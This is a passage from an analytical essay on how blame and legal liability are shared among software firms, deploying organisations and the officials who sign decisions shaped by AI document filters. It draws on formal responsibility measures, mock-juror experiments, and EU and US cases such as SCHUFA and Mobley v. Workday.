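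Measuring blame by a firm's actual beliefs favours firms that don't test their systems or keep records. A firm that never tested its system might honestly have thought that an omission had a 1% chance of leading to a wrong refusal. Its degree of blame would then be 0.01, compared with 0.54 for a competitor that built an identical system and studied it. Judging both firms by what proper testing would have shown removes this advantage, but it requires deciding how much testing a firm owes the people its system affects.

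A third option is to use people's beliefs after the event. Once the letter turns up, everyone at the agency is nearly certain that the refusal was wrong, and the officer's figure approaches 1. Investigators can do this without noticing, so it helps to record which set of beliefs each figure is based on.

The firm's degree of blame also depends on how we describe the outcome. Suppose the true rate of lost letters is 0.15%, roughly the highest rate that remained plausible after the firm tested 2,000 files and found no lost letters. The firm's degree of blame for this particular man's wrong refusal is then about 0.0015. But with 50,000 claims a year, some claimant is almost certain to lose a benefit in this way, and the firm's degree of blame for that outcome is nearly 1. Fischer and Tognazzini disagree with Vargas about how finely to describe a foreseeable harm, and here the description determines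 whether the degree of blame is 0.0015 or nearly 1.

### More than one cause of the missing letter

When two faults overlap, one party's degree of responsibility can fall, oddly, because another party also made a mistake. Suppose a clerk labelled the letter wrongly, so that the system would have discarded it as an advertisement, and the firm's policy would have dropped it even with the right label. Correcting either fault alone would have left the letter hidden. k is now 1 for both the clerk and the firm, so the clerk's mistake has halved the firm's degree of responsibility to 1/2. The clerk's is also 1/2, and the officer's is still 1.

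Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this conflicts with a standard principle of American injury law, under which one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the harm. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, which seems right. The agency can learn from a figure of 1/2 that fixing one fault would not have been enough. This is useful to an engineer, but it gives the claimant no reason to blame the firm half as much.

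The measure also has the opposite problem. It assigns a degree of 1 to a man who casts the only vote in an election, and to each of the hundred people who elect someone 100–99, although the hundred may feel that their responsibility is more diffuse. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal or typical, which is known to affect which causes people pick out. That could matter for the officer, because refusing a claim with thin evidence is normal and hiding a specialist's letter probably isn't. But deciding what counts as normal for document filters is partly a judgement about how firms ought to build them.

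### Responsibility for leaving nobody responsible

More recent formal work considers the order in which people act. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever the others did. In their example, two factories on a river each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first, and factory B sees what A has done. If both dump their waste, neither is responsible in this sense, because A couldn't have stopped B from dumping, and A had already dumped enough to kill the fish when B chose.

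But if A had held back, B alone would have decided whether the fish lived and would have been clearly responsible for killing them. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, knowing the earlier choices, then somebody is always responsible for a bad outcome at order n or lower.

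In the claims case the firm acts first and the officer second. If she can see what the firm left out, she could have prevented the wrong refusal, so she is responsible in the ordinary, first-order sense. If the firm leaves out the letter without her knowing, the case falls outside their model, because she doesn't know the firm's choice, but the idea extends to it naturally. She couldn't guarantee a right decision, and neither could the firm, since an officer who has read a letter may still ignore it. But by showing her the letter, the firm would have ensured that someone was responsible for any wrong refusal. On this extension the firm has second-order responsibility, for much the same reason as the nurse who hands over a patient without mentioning an allergy.

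The approach has a serious weakness in how it treats signers. A signer who can refuse could nearly always have prevented the outcome, so a model that assumes she knew everything that came before will nearly always assign her responsibility. Applying it carelessly to real organisations would turn signers into moral crumple zones by definition.

### Contribution and duty

Measures like these are most useful for comparing designs. If the firm's policy omits 200 such letters a year and the 0.54 figure is right, the firm should expect about 108 wrong refusals. If listing the omitted documents led officers to find half of the letters, it would prevent about 54 of those refusals. An agency could similarly use the entropy measure to check whether giving officers the full file makes their decisions depend on anything besides the system.

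Degrees of responsibility and blame can't measure what the firm and the officer owed the claimant. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. They note that Truman was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done. A firm that withholds a letter because it expects the officer to misread it could have the same degree of blame, 0.54, as one that withholds it to meet a refusal target.

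*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* separates causal responsibility from role responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position. It proposes that a duty should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties. A duty to read every full file is not achievable under a quota of forty-eight claims a day. Yet an officer working under that quota and one with a free afternoon have the same degree of blame if both sign the refusal believing that there is a 0.05 chance the man is eligible, even though only the second had time to open the file.

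## How people assign blame in experiments

People in organisations have to decide questions that a formula can't settle, such as whether the officer ought to have opened the file. Psychologists and legal scholars study how people make these judgments, usually by giving volunteers a story or a simulated task in which something goes wrong and asking who is responsible. Some studies measure how responsible a person feels for a decision she made with a system's help, and others measure how responsible outsiders think she is. The outsiders' judgments are closer to what the benefits officer would face from a manager or a tribunal.

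### Choosing among the options that are left

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone got into difficulty, and had seven seconds each time to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, so that some participants could still select all six, while others could select four, two or one. The right action stayed available until the last video, in which the researchers made every action end in a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

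Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two or six, and the latter two groups felt about equally responsible. Participants with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups, and ratings of the system differed only between participants with one action and those with six.

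If the drone result carries over to hiring, a manager who picks one of two applicants that software has selected from 200 will feel about as responsible as if she had chosen from the whole list. The benefits officer may likewise feel that a refusal is fully hers as long as the screen lets her choose between "refuse" and "ask for more evidence", no matter who selected the four documents. This helps an organisation that wants careful signers, because it can remove bad options without making people stop caring. But it also makes a signer's sense of responsibility a poor warning sign, because the system can take over most of the decision before she feels any difference.

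Faas and colleagues warn that designers may offer pseudo-choices, options that appear on the screen but cannot help. They think rejecting all the actions was one of these, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. They also found that accuracy improved only when a single action was left, so the only restriction that helped the drone was the one that made people feel less responsible.

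No available action could have prevented the final crash, yet participants with two or more options still felt responsible, since they had no way to know that every option was bad. Their sense of responsibility followed the control they seemed to have.

Participants in the experiment were not experts, and they rated their responsibility after a single staged failure in which no real drone crashed. The sample was large enough to detect medium-sized differences, but the experiment could have missed a modest drop between six options and two. The more serious limit for the claims case is that participants could see the greyed-out actions, and the system removed only unsafe ones. The claims officer can't see the specialist's letter, which was the most useful document in the file.

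A person may also feel more responsible because her partner is a machine. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 participants. The participants read about a bank team, made up of a person and either an AI system or a human colleague, that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. They divided responsibility between the two team members on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the person was fully responsible.

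In the fourth study, participants who imagined being on the team gave themselves 55.6 points when their partner was an AI and 45.3 when it was a colleague. Participants who judged a stranger called Jo gave Jo 64.1 and 55.1. An AI partner therefore added about ten points to the human's share in both groups, and Jo got about nine points more than participants gave themselves. In another study, the effect was about as large for a filing error that made another team work overtime as for falsified financial information. The researchers attribute part of the effect to people regarding an AI as less free to act than a colleague.

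The scale probably exaggerates the effect, because it let participants blame only the two team members. Participants who thought the bank or the software firm was mostly to blame could not say so, and any blame they were unwilling to assign to a machine went to Jo by default. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

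### How mock jurors judge doctors

Radiologists sign off on decisions much as the officer does, and researchers have tested how people assign blame when a radiologist disagrees with the software. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published a randomised study of this in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality.

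In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, so its agreement helped the radiologist a little at most. When the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, nearly three quarters sided with the patient, an increase of almost 20 percentage points over the story without AI.

A doctor who knows these figures has a reason to follow the software even when she trusts her own judgement more. But the jurors may still have been fair to blame a radiologist more when they knew the software had been right, because a correct warning gives him a reason to look again and makes it harder for him to say that he could not have known.

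Some jurors learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "nothing abnormal" results that are wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share of jurors who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning of a bleed. The scan, the warning and his wrong conclusion were the same in both versions of the case. In one, he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of jurors thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read it once, compared with 53% when he read it twice.

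The extra reading is some evidence of care, which gave the jurors a reason to be more lenient. An agency could apply this by having officers record a first judgement before they see the system's recommendation. But that judgement would still rest on the four documents, and the agency might adopt the procedure mainly because it looks good in a dispute.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Every participant read about a cancer patient whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. The physician had given either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the hospital's AI system had recommended either the same dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful practitioner could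 have made the same decision.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The patient received the same dose and suffered the same harm in each pair of columns, so the difference within a pair comes from whether the software agreed with the physician. US adults rated the physician 0.42 points more reasonable when it did, whichever dose the physician chose. The software's agreement significantly affected German physicians' ratings only for the non-standard dose, and German adults' ratings only for the standard one. The effects are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of 4, so participants generally leaned towards calling the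 physician reasonable.

These results suggest that disagreeing with a system can expose a signer to blame even if her employer never penalises it. An officer who wrongly grants a claim that the screen marked "refuse" will probably look worse than one who made the same mistake with the screen's support. Yet software may protect a signer from blame less than a human adviser would. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), observers considered a decision-maker less responsible when he followed a human's advice than when he followed an AI's. They did not punish him any less, though, so ratings of responsibility may not reliably predict sanctions.

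### When the designers are part of the story

Studies in which mock jurors judge only a doctor can't show whether blaming a designer reduces blame on the person who signed the decision. The experiments in *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), come closer to testing this. Their 780 participants read about a hospital triage system that wrongly classed a patient as low priority, after which the patient died. Every version of the story mentioned the system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

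The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. She either had to authorise each classification, supervised the system and could step in when necessary, or had no part once it was running. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were much the same whether she authorised or supervised, but changed sharply when she had no part, most of all for the nurse. Participants seem to have cared whether a person was involved, but hardly at all about how closely.

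The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the design. In a good design, the system responded to the reasons that the people involved would consider decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to at least one person who understood what it could and couldn't do. When the design failed these requirements, participants' ratings of the IT staff and the board changed significantly, which the researchers interpret as blame moving up the chain. Ratings of the nurse did not change. Participants thus assigned blame much as the argument against a fixed sum recommends, blaming the designers more without blaming the nurse less.

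The abstract describes the effect on IT staff and the board as pronounced, but design quality accounted for only about 2% and 3% of the variation in their ratings, which is small by the usual conventions. The paper's text also gives no average ratings for the second experiment, so it is hard to tell whether participants blamed the nurse a little or a lot.

Other participants did let a designer reduce the user's share. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), ratings of the human user fell when the researchers added a developer to the story, significantly so in the version where the AI had a medium degree of independence. This may conflict with the hospital study because the hospital stories always mentioned the designers and varied only how well they had done their work, whereas here a new person was added. Perhaps people excuse a user somewhat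 when they are reminded that someone else was involved, whatever that person did. That would be a strange reason to excuse the officer, whose knowledge and control are the same whether or not anyone mentions the software firm.

The same researchers found that participants judged a developer who ignored test results for profit about as harshly as one who ran no tests. If that is right, ordinary people don't blame developers less for their ignorance when they chose not to test. But the two stories also differed in how independent the AI was, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's ignorance.

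Another experiment examined what happens to the blame that people first assign to the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 US mock jurors each judge two accidents involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or the deletion of business data. The jurors divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the points again.

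One juror assigned 10 points of fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the juror gave the victim 25, the company 30 and the user 45. The company's share fell, although the AI was its own system. Another juror who started with the same figures moved the AI's 15 points to the company.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of that blame to the victim or the user. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because the shares must total 100 and the remaining ones grow when one party is removed. Counting only increases beyond that proportional growth leaves 26 of 95 (27%). Even this lower figure suggests a risk in the claims case that if the agency tells the claimant "you can't blame a computer", people might blame the officer more, or ask why the claimant hadn't made sure that she received his specialist's letter.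 But nobody in these stories approved a formal decision, so they are only indirect evidence about people who sign decisions.

### What doctors say about their own responsibility

In *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* (2024), Huang, Lim and colleagues interviewed 30 doctors at a large public hospital in Singapore. The researchers described a fictional surgeon, Max, who treats a tourist from South India with the antibiotic that an AI system recommends. The hospital had trained the system on data from its own past patients. The tourist's infection is caused by a bacterium that is resistant to that antibiotic and is common in India but rare in Singapore, and she gets worse.

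Twenty-two of the doctors (73%) held Max liable as the final decision-maker. One of them said, "You can't blame a machine." One doctor thought the hospital was responsible because Max had followed its policy. Another wanted to know who had introduced the system and how well they had tested it.

Earlier in the interviews, the researchers had checked whether the 30 doctors would notice the problem with the training data. Fourteen noticed it only after the interviewer prompted them to think about where the data came from, and six never addressed it. Since 22 doctors held the prescriber liable for harm from this problem, at least 12 of them had not noticed it unprompted. These doctors may think that the prescriber should have noticed it, or that liability does not depend on what she could have known.

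The interviewees may also have been predicting who would be blamed rather than judging who should be. The doctor who said that you can't blame a machine added that this was "not ideal but that's the way it is". Thirty interviews at one hospital, where the staff already used a simpler prescribing system, cannot show what doctors elsewhere think.

Interviewees in Europe gave similar answers, but with more unease. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, of whom 14 said that the decision remains the physician's. Three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them or come close to doing so. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, most UK participants put final responsibility on clinicians, but a doctor who signs treatment orders asked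 "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" if the advice is wrong. Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* expect to answer for errors even though they don't control the tools' design. Patients in that study also wanted a physician behind every decision.

These interviews conflict with some surveys. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a research protocol that reviews earlier work, states that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, whereas physicians more often name developers and institutions. Huang and colleagues asked whether Max should be liable, which may partly explain the conflict because it draws attention to Max.

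Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and studies of other people who sign off on decisions often measure something other than blame. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) measured how fair 7,651 participants considered the procedure when a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm made sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Someone could think it fair for a judge to consult a risk score and still blame her when the score misleads her.

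### From the blame people give to the blame a signer deserves

The nurse in the hospital stories partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because participants blamed her no less when the design was worse. In a crumple zone, the technology's reputation is also protected, but that did not happen here, because participants held the IT staff and the board responsible too. The stories, however, introduced all of these people by name or role. After a real accident, a newspaper reader may hear only about the nurse, so experiments of this kind may underestimate how often crumple zones form.

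An average rating can't show whether participants blamed the nurse fairly, because people could give the same rating whether or not she could have corrected the system. If she could see the patient's symptoms and had time to correct the system, its poor design gave her little excuse, and participants were right not to lower her rating. If the design hid the symptoms from her, they should have lowered it.

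The jurors in Bernstein's study illustrate the same difficulty. One sentence about error rates moved a sixth of them to the radiologist's side, although he had behaved no differently. Neither percentage shows how much blame he deserved. Jurors sympathized with him because the software was fallible, but if he knew that its reassurances were often wrong, he had less excuse for relying on them. A philosopher who follows Strawson might give these reactions more authority, because on that view our practices of blaming settle who is responsible. She would still have to choose between the reactions of jurors who had heard the error rate and those of jurors who hadn't.

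The experiments help predict whom people will blame and show which facts influence them. But none varied which information a system withheld from the signer, the most important fact in the claims case. Faas and colleagues removed actions but left them visible on the screen. The follow-up on radiologists varied when the doctor saw the AI's warning, but he always saw it before deciding. In Bernstein's brain bleed case, the radiologist had the scan showing the bleed, however hard it was to see.

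An experiment could test this directly by keeping the wrong refusal the same and changing only what happened to the specialist's letter. In one version, the letter would be one click away, under a notice that read "showing 4 of 12 documents". In another, the system would remove it without trace. Participants would rate the officer, the agency and the firm separately, so they could blame one without excusing another. The officer is blameworthy only in the first version, so participants who blamed her equally in both would clearly be mistaken, however blame ought to be shared.

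## How the law divides liability

A court decides whether a particular rule obliges a particular party to pay compensation, give an explanation or change its practice. This is a narrower question than the one a juror in an experiment decides, and the answer can differ from a moral judgement in either direction. A manufacturer may have to compensate a person its product injured even though its staff took every reasonable care. A firm that behaved badly may owe a claimant nothing because the law doesn't protect him against that kind of loss. Judges and lawmakers in several areas of law have had to respond to the software firm's defence in the claims case, that somebody else made the decision.

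### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On a narrow reading, the article would not apply to any decision that a clerk approved, however the firm had calculated the result.

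The German credit agency SCHUFA relied on that reading. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

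In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this was the first judgment in which the Court interpreted Article 22. The Court applied the article's three conditions to the score instead of the loan refusal.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble describes a decision as something that may include a "measure" affecting a person. The Court thought this broad enough to cover the calculation of how likely someone is to repay a loan.
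2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by itself.
3. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her to a similar degree. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

The Court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly", even if one of the lender's employees signs the refusal.

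The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could not get one from the bank either, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. This is very close to a responsibility gap in which no one can answer, and the Court avoided it by giving the duty to explain to SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated.

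Article 22 prohibits a firm from producing a score that counts as a decision unless the score is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Under the judgment, whether a supplier of information counts as a decision-maker depends on how much weight the recipient gives the information. If a bank's staff actually weigh an applicant's income, savings and score together, producing the score is not a decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* advises lenders who want to stay outside Article 22 to show that they assess the applicant as a whole, for example by documenting human involvement. A real review by the bank therefore protects the credit agency too, although the agency has little control over whether the bank does one.

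Under guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a real review requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. The benefits officer had the authority, but she saw only four of the twelve documents, so the agency might struggle to show that a person had properly reviewed the claim.

### Tools and results

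The SCHUFA judgment may not apply to the software firm in the claims case, because the Court ruled on a probability and the claims system selects documents. That difference is probably not decisive. The selection is just as automated, and it largely determines the outcome if officers nearly always refuse claims that seem poorly supported. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reported that regulators had indicated the reasoning could extend beyond credit scoring.

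The firm's legal role is a bigger obstacle to applying Article 22. SCHUFA collected data and sold scores on its own account, which made it a "controller", the GDPR's term for a body that decides why and how to process personal data. A firm that runs a document filter on an agency's instructions is more likely to be a "processor", which acts for a controller and has narrower duties. The agency would then be the controller both when the system selected the documents and when the officer signed the refusal. The claimant would have to ask the agency for his explanation, and the agency would have to get it from the firm. Article 22 therefore applies more easily to a designer who sells results than to one who sells a tool, even if both use the same curation policy.

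### Explaining a score and proving that it mattered

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her indicated that her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person in her position has a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that if a firm claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator can examine the material privately. The duty to explain fell on the firm that made the assessment, although the phone operator had refused the contract.

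This standard would help the claimant more than an explanation that covers only a recommendation, because an account of the procedure actually applied to his file would have to mention that the system chose four documents and left out eight. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), a German consumer article, adds that a firm can explain a score by showing how different data would have changed it.

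People have found it harder to prove that a score decided their case. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria presumed that the score had been decisive unless SCHUFA showed otherwise. The court thought it very unusual for a mass-market lender to accept someone with a negative SCHUFA result, and awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. Two months later, in OLG Nürnberg (2025), a higher court in the same state required more than a possibility that the score had influenced the lender, and held that a score is not a decision if the lender treats it as only one criterion. PayTechLaw found that the higher regional courts regularly demanded concrete evidence and dismissed claims without it. Few applicants have such evidence, because they can't see how a bank reached its decision.

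Germany's Federal Court of Justice eased this burden on 21 October 2026. A claimant now only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company turned her down at around the same time (Berliner Zeitung, *Schufa-Urteil*, 2026). The court will then presume that the score was decisive. SCHUFA can try to rebut this presumption, and it can obtain its customers' records more easily than a rejected applicant can. The judges still overturned four rulings in favour of consumers, because the lower court had not established whether the consumers had suffered any disadvantage. But they agreed that the explanations SCHUFA gave in 2023 were inadequate, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). Reuters also reports that a German law applying from 20 November 2026 obliges SCHUFA to explain its calculations clearly, even to people who have not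 been refused a contract.

In the claims case, a presumption like this would mean that the claimant did not have to prove what the officer was thinking. He would only need to show that the system prepared his file and that the officer then refused his claim. If the agency had kept evidence that the officer opened the other documents, it could present that in response.

### What the AI Act requires a signer to see and do

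The GDPR cases concern scores that have already done harm. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets out duties intended to make a signer's review effective before harm occurs. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit assessment and judging eligibility for public benefits.

Article 14 addresses the provider, which is the Act's term for the company that develops a system and places it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to

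- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, especially if the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
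- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Another article lets a person affected by such a decision ask the deployer what part the system played.

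Article 14 doesn't expressly require that the overseer be able to see what the system left out. The requirement is arguably implied, since the officer can't notice that something has gone wrong if her screen presents four documents as the whole file. A notice reading "showing 4 of 12 documents" would do more to meet Article 14 than a long manual on the ranking algorithm. But a firm could argue from the words "appropriate and proportionate" that officers need only a general warning.

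Article 26 doesn't mention time either, although "support" could reasonably include it. An agency with a quota of forty-eight claims a day would struggle to show that it supports its overseers, though it might reply that the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If Green is right that people can't reliably oversee such systems, a firm and an agency could fulfil every duty on paper while officers kept missing errors.

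The firm might also argue that its system isn't high-risk. The Act exempts a listed system that doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, including one that performs only a preparatory task, and the preamble gives software that indexes and searches files as an example. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the firm could not claim it for software that scores a claimant's eligibility, but it might for a filter that only selects documents. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU refused to treat a credit score as merely preparatory because the bank's decision depended so heavily on it. The same reasoning should rule out the exemption here, since a filter that removes eight of twelve documents before anyone reads them materially influences the outcome. But the provider first assesses whether its own system is exempt, so a filter could be in use for years before anyone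 challenged that assessment.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. A regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The deadline for stand-alone systems, such as those for employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). High-risk systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new dates apply to both providers and deployers, but both must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

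Even when the duties apply, regulators will enforce them mainly through fines. A claimant who wants compensation needs a different law, and the European Commission abandoned its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025.

### Software as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to compensate people for harm from defective products, without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software and AI. It applies whether the software runs on the user's own device or in the cloud, according to heise online's *EU directive*. The law firm Reed Smith notes that manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

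The directive covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give 9 December, the date in the original text, but *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) corrected it in May. A system that an agency installed in 2024 stays under the old regime unless a later substantial modification or update brings it under the new one (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Suppliers update AI systems often, so disputes over what counts as substantial seem likely.

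Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person isn't reduced because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Suppose diagnostic software fails to show a radiologist the one image in a scan that contains a tumour, and he carelessly signs the report without checking the images it left out. If the software was defective and the defect contributed to the patient's injury, she can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. The rule resembles the view that one person's blame doesn't reduce another's.

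The firm might argue that its software worked and only the information misled the doctor. In 2021 the CJEU held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. But the newspaper's purpose was to carry an article, while a document filter's purpose is to find the documents that matter, so a filter that misses an important one may itself be defective. Even so, a single mistake doesn't prove a defect, because a court has to consider how much safety people are entitled to expect.

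The directive wouldn't help the man who lost his disability benefit, even if he lived in the EU, because it doesn't cover financial loss alone. It compensates people for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for property damage and data loss. If two firms sold filters with the same flaw, one to a hospital and the other to a benefits agency, perhaps only the first would have to compensate the people its filter harmed.

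### The software vendor as the employer's agent

In the United States, Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday is the main test of whether a designer can be liable for decisions that its customers make. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and every one rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminates against Black, disabled and older applicants. Because the employers are Workday's customers, he needed a legal theory that would apply employment law to Workday itself. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), he argued that Workday acted as an employment agency, an indirect employer or the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the discrimination laws, filed a brief supporting him.

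The agent theory succeeded at the first stage because US discrimination statutes include an employer's agents in their definition of "employer". In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. She contrasted this with software that only applies an employer's own criteria. An employer that sorts applicants in a spreadsheet hasn't delegated anything to the spreadsheet's maker. Mobley, however, alleged that Workday's software helped choose candidates by recommending some and rejecting others.

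By this test, the designer of a document filter is less exposed to liability than Workday, because the filter doesn't recommend or reject anyone. The designer would argue that the agency delegated a search and kept the decision. A claimant could answer that judging which evidence matters is part of an officer's traditional function, and that the agency has delegated it to the designer.

No court has ruled on the facts of the case, but on 16 May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily allowed the age-discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the judge replied that Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy of using the system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants".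 Workday can ask her to reconsider after the parties have exchanged evidence, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*.

In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Judge Lin let the claims continue in an order of 6 March. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing, 2026) concluded that the order had changed very little. The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint on 27 March, which *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites in discussing the agent theory. The court has ordered Workday to hand over a list of the companies that use its AI hiring tools,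 according to *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself* (Flanagan, 2026), a post on a recruitment company's blog.

If Mobley wins, Workday could be liable for disparate impact it didn't intend or even know about. A finding of liability would then show much more about the product's effects than about the moral blame of Workday's staff. Workday's customers would also remain liable for their own hiring, even if Workday acted as their agent.

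### A biased supervisor and an unbiased manager

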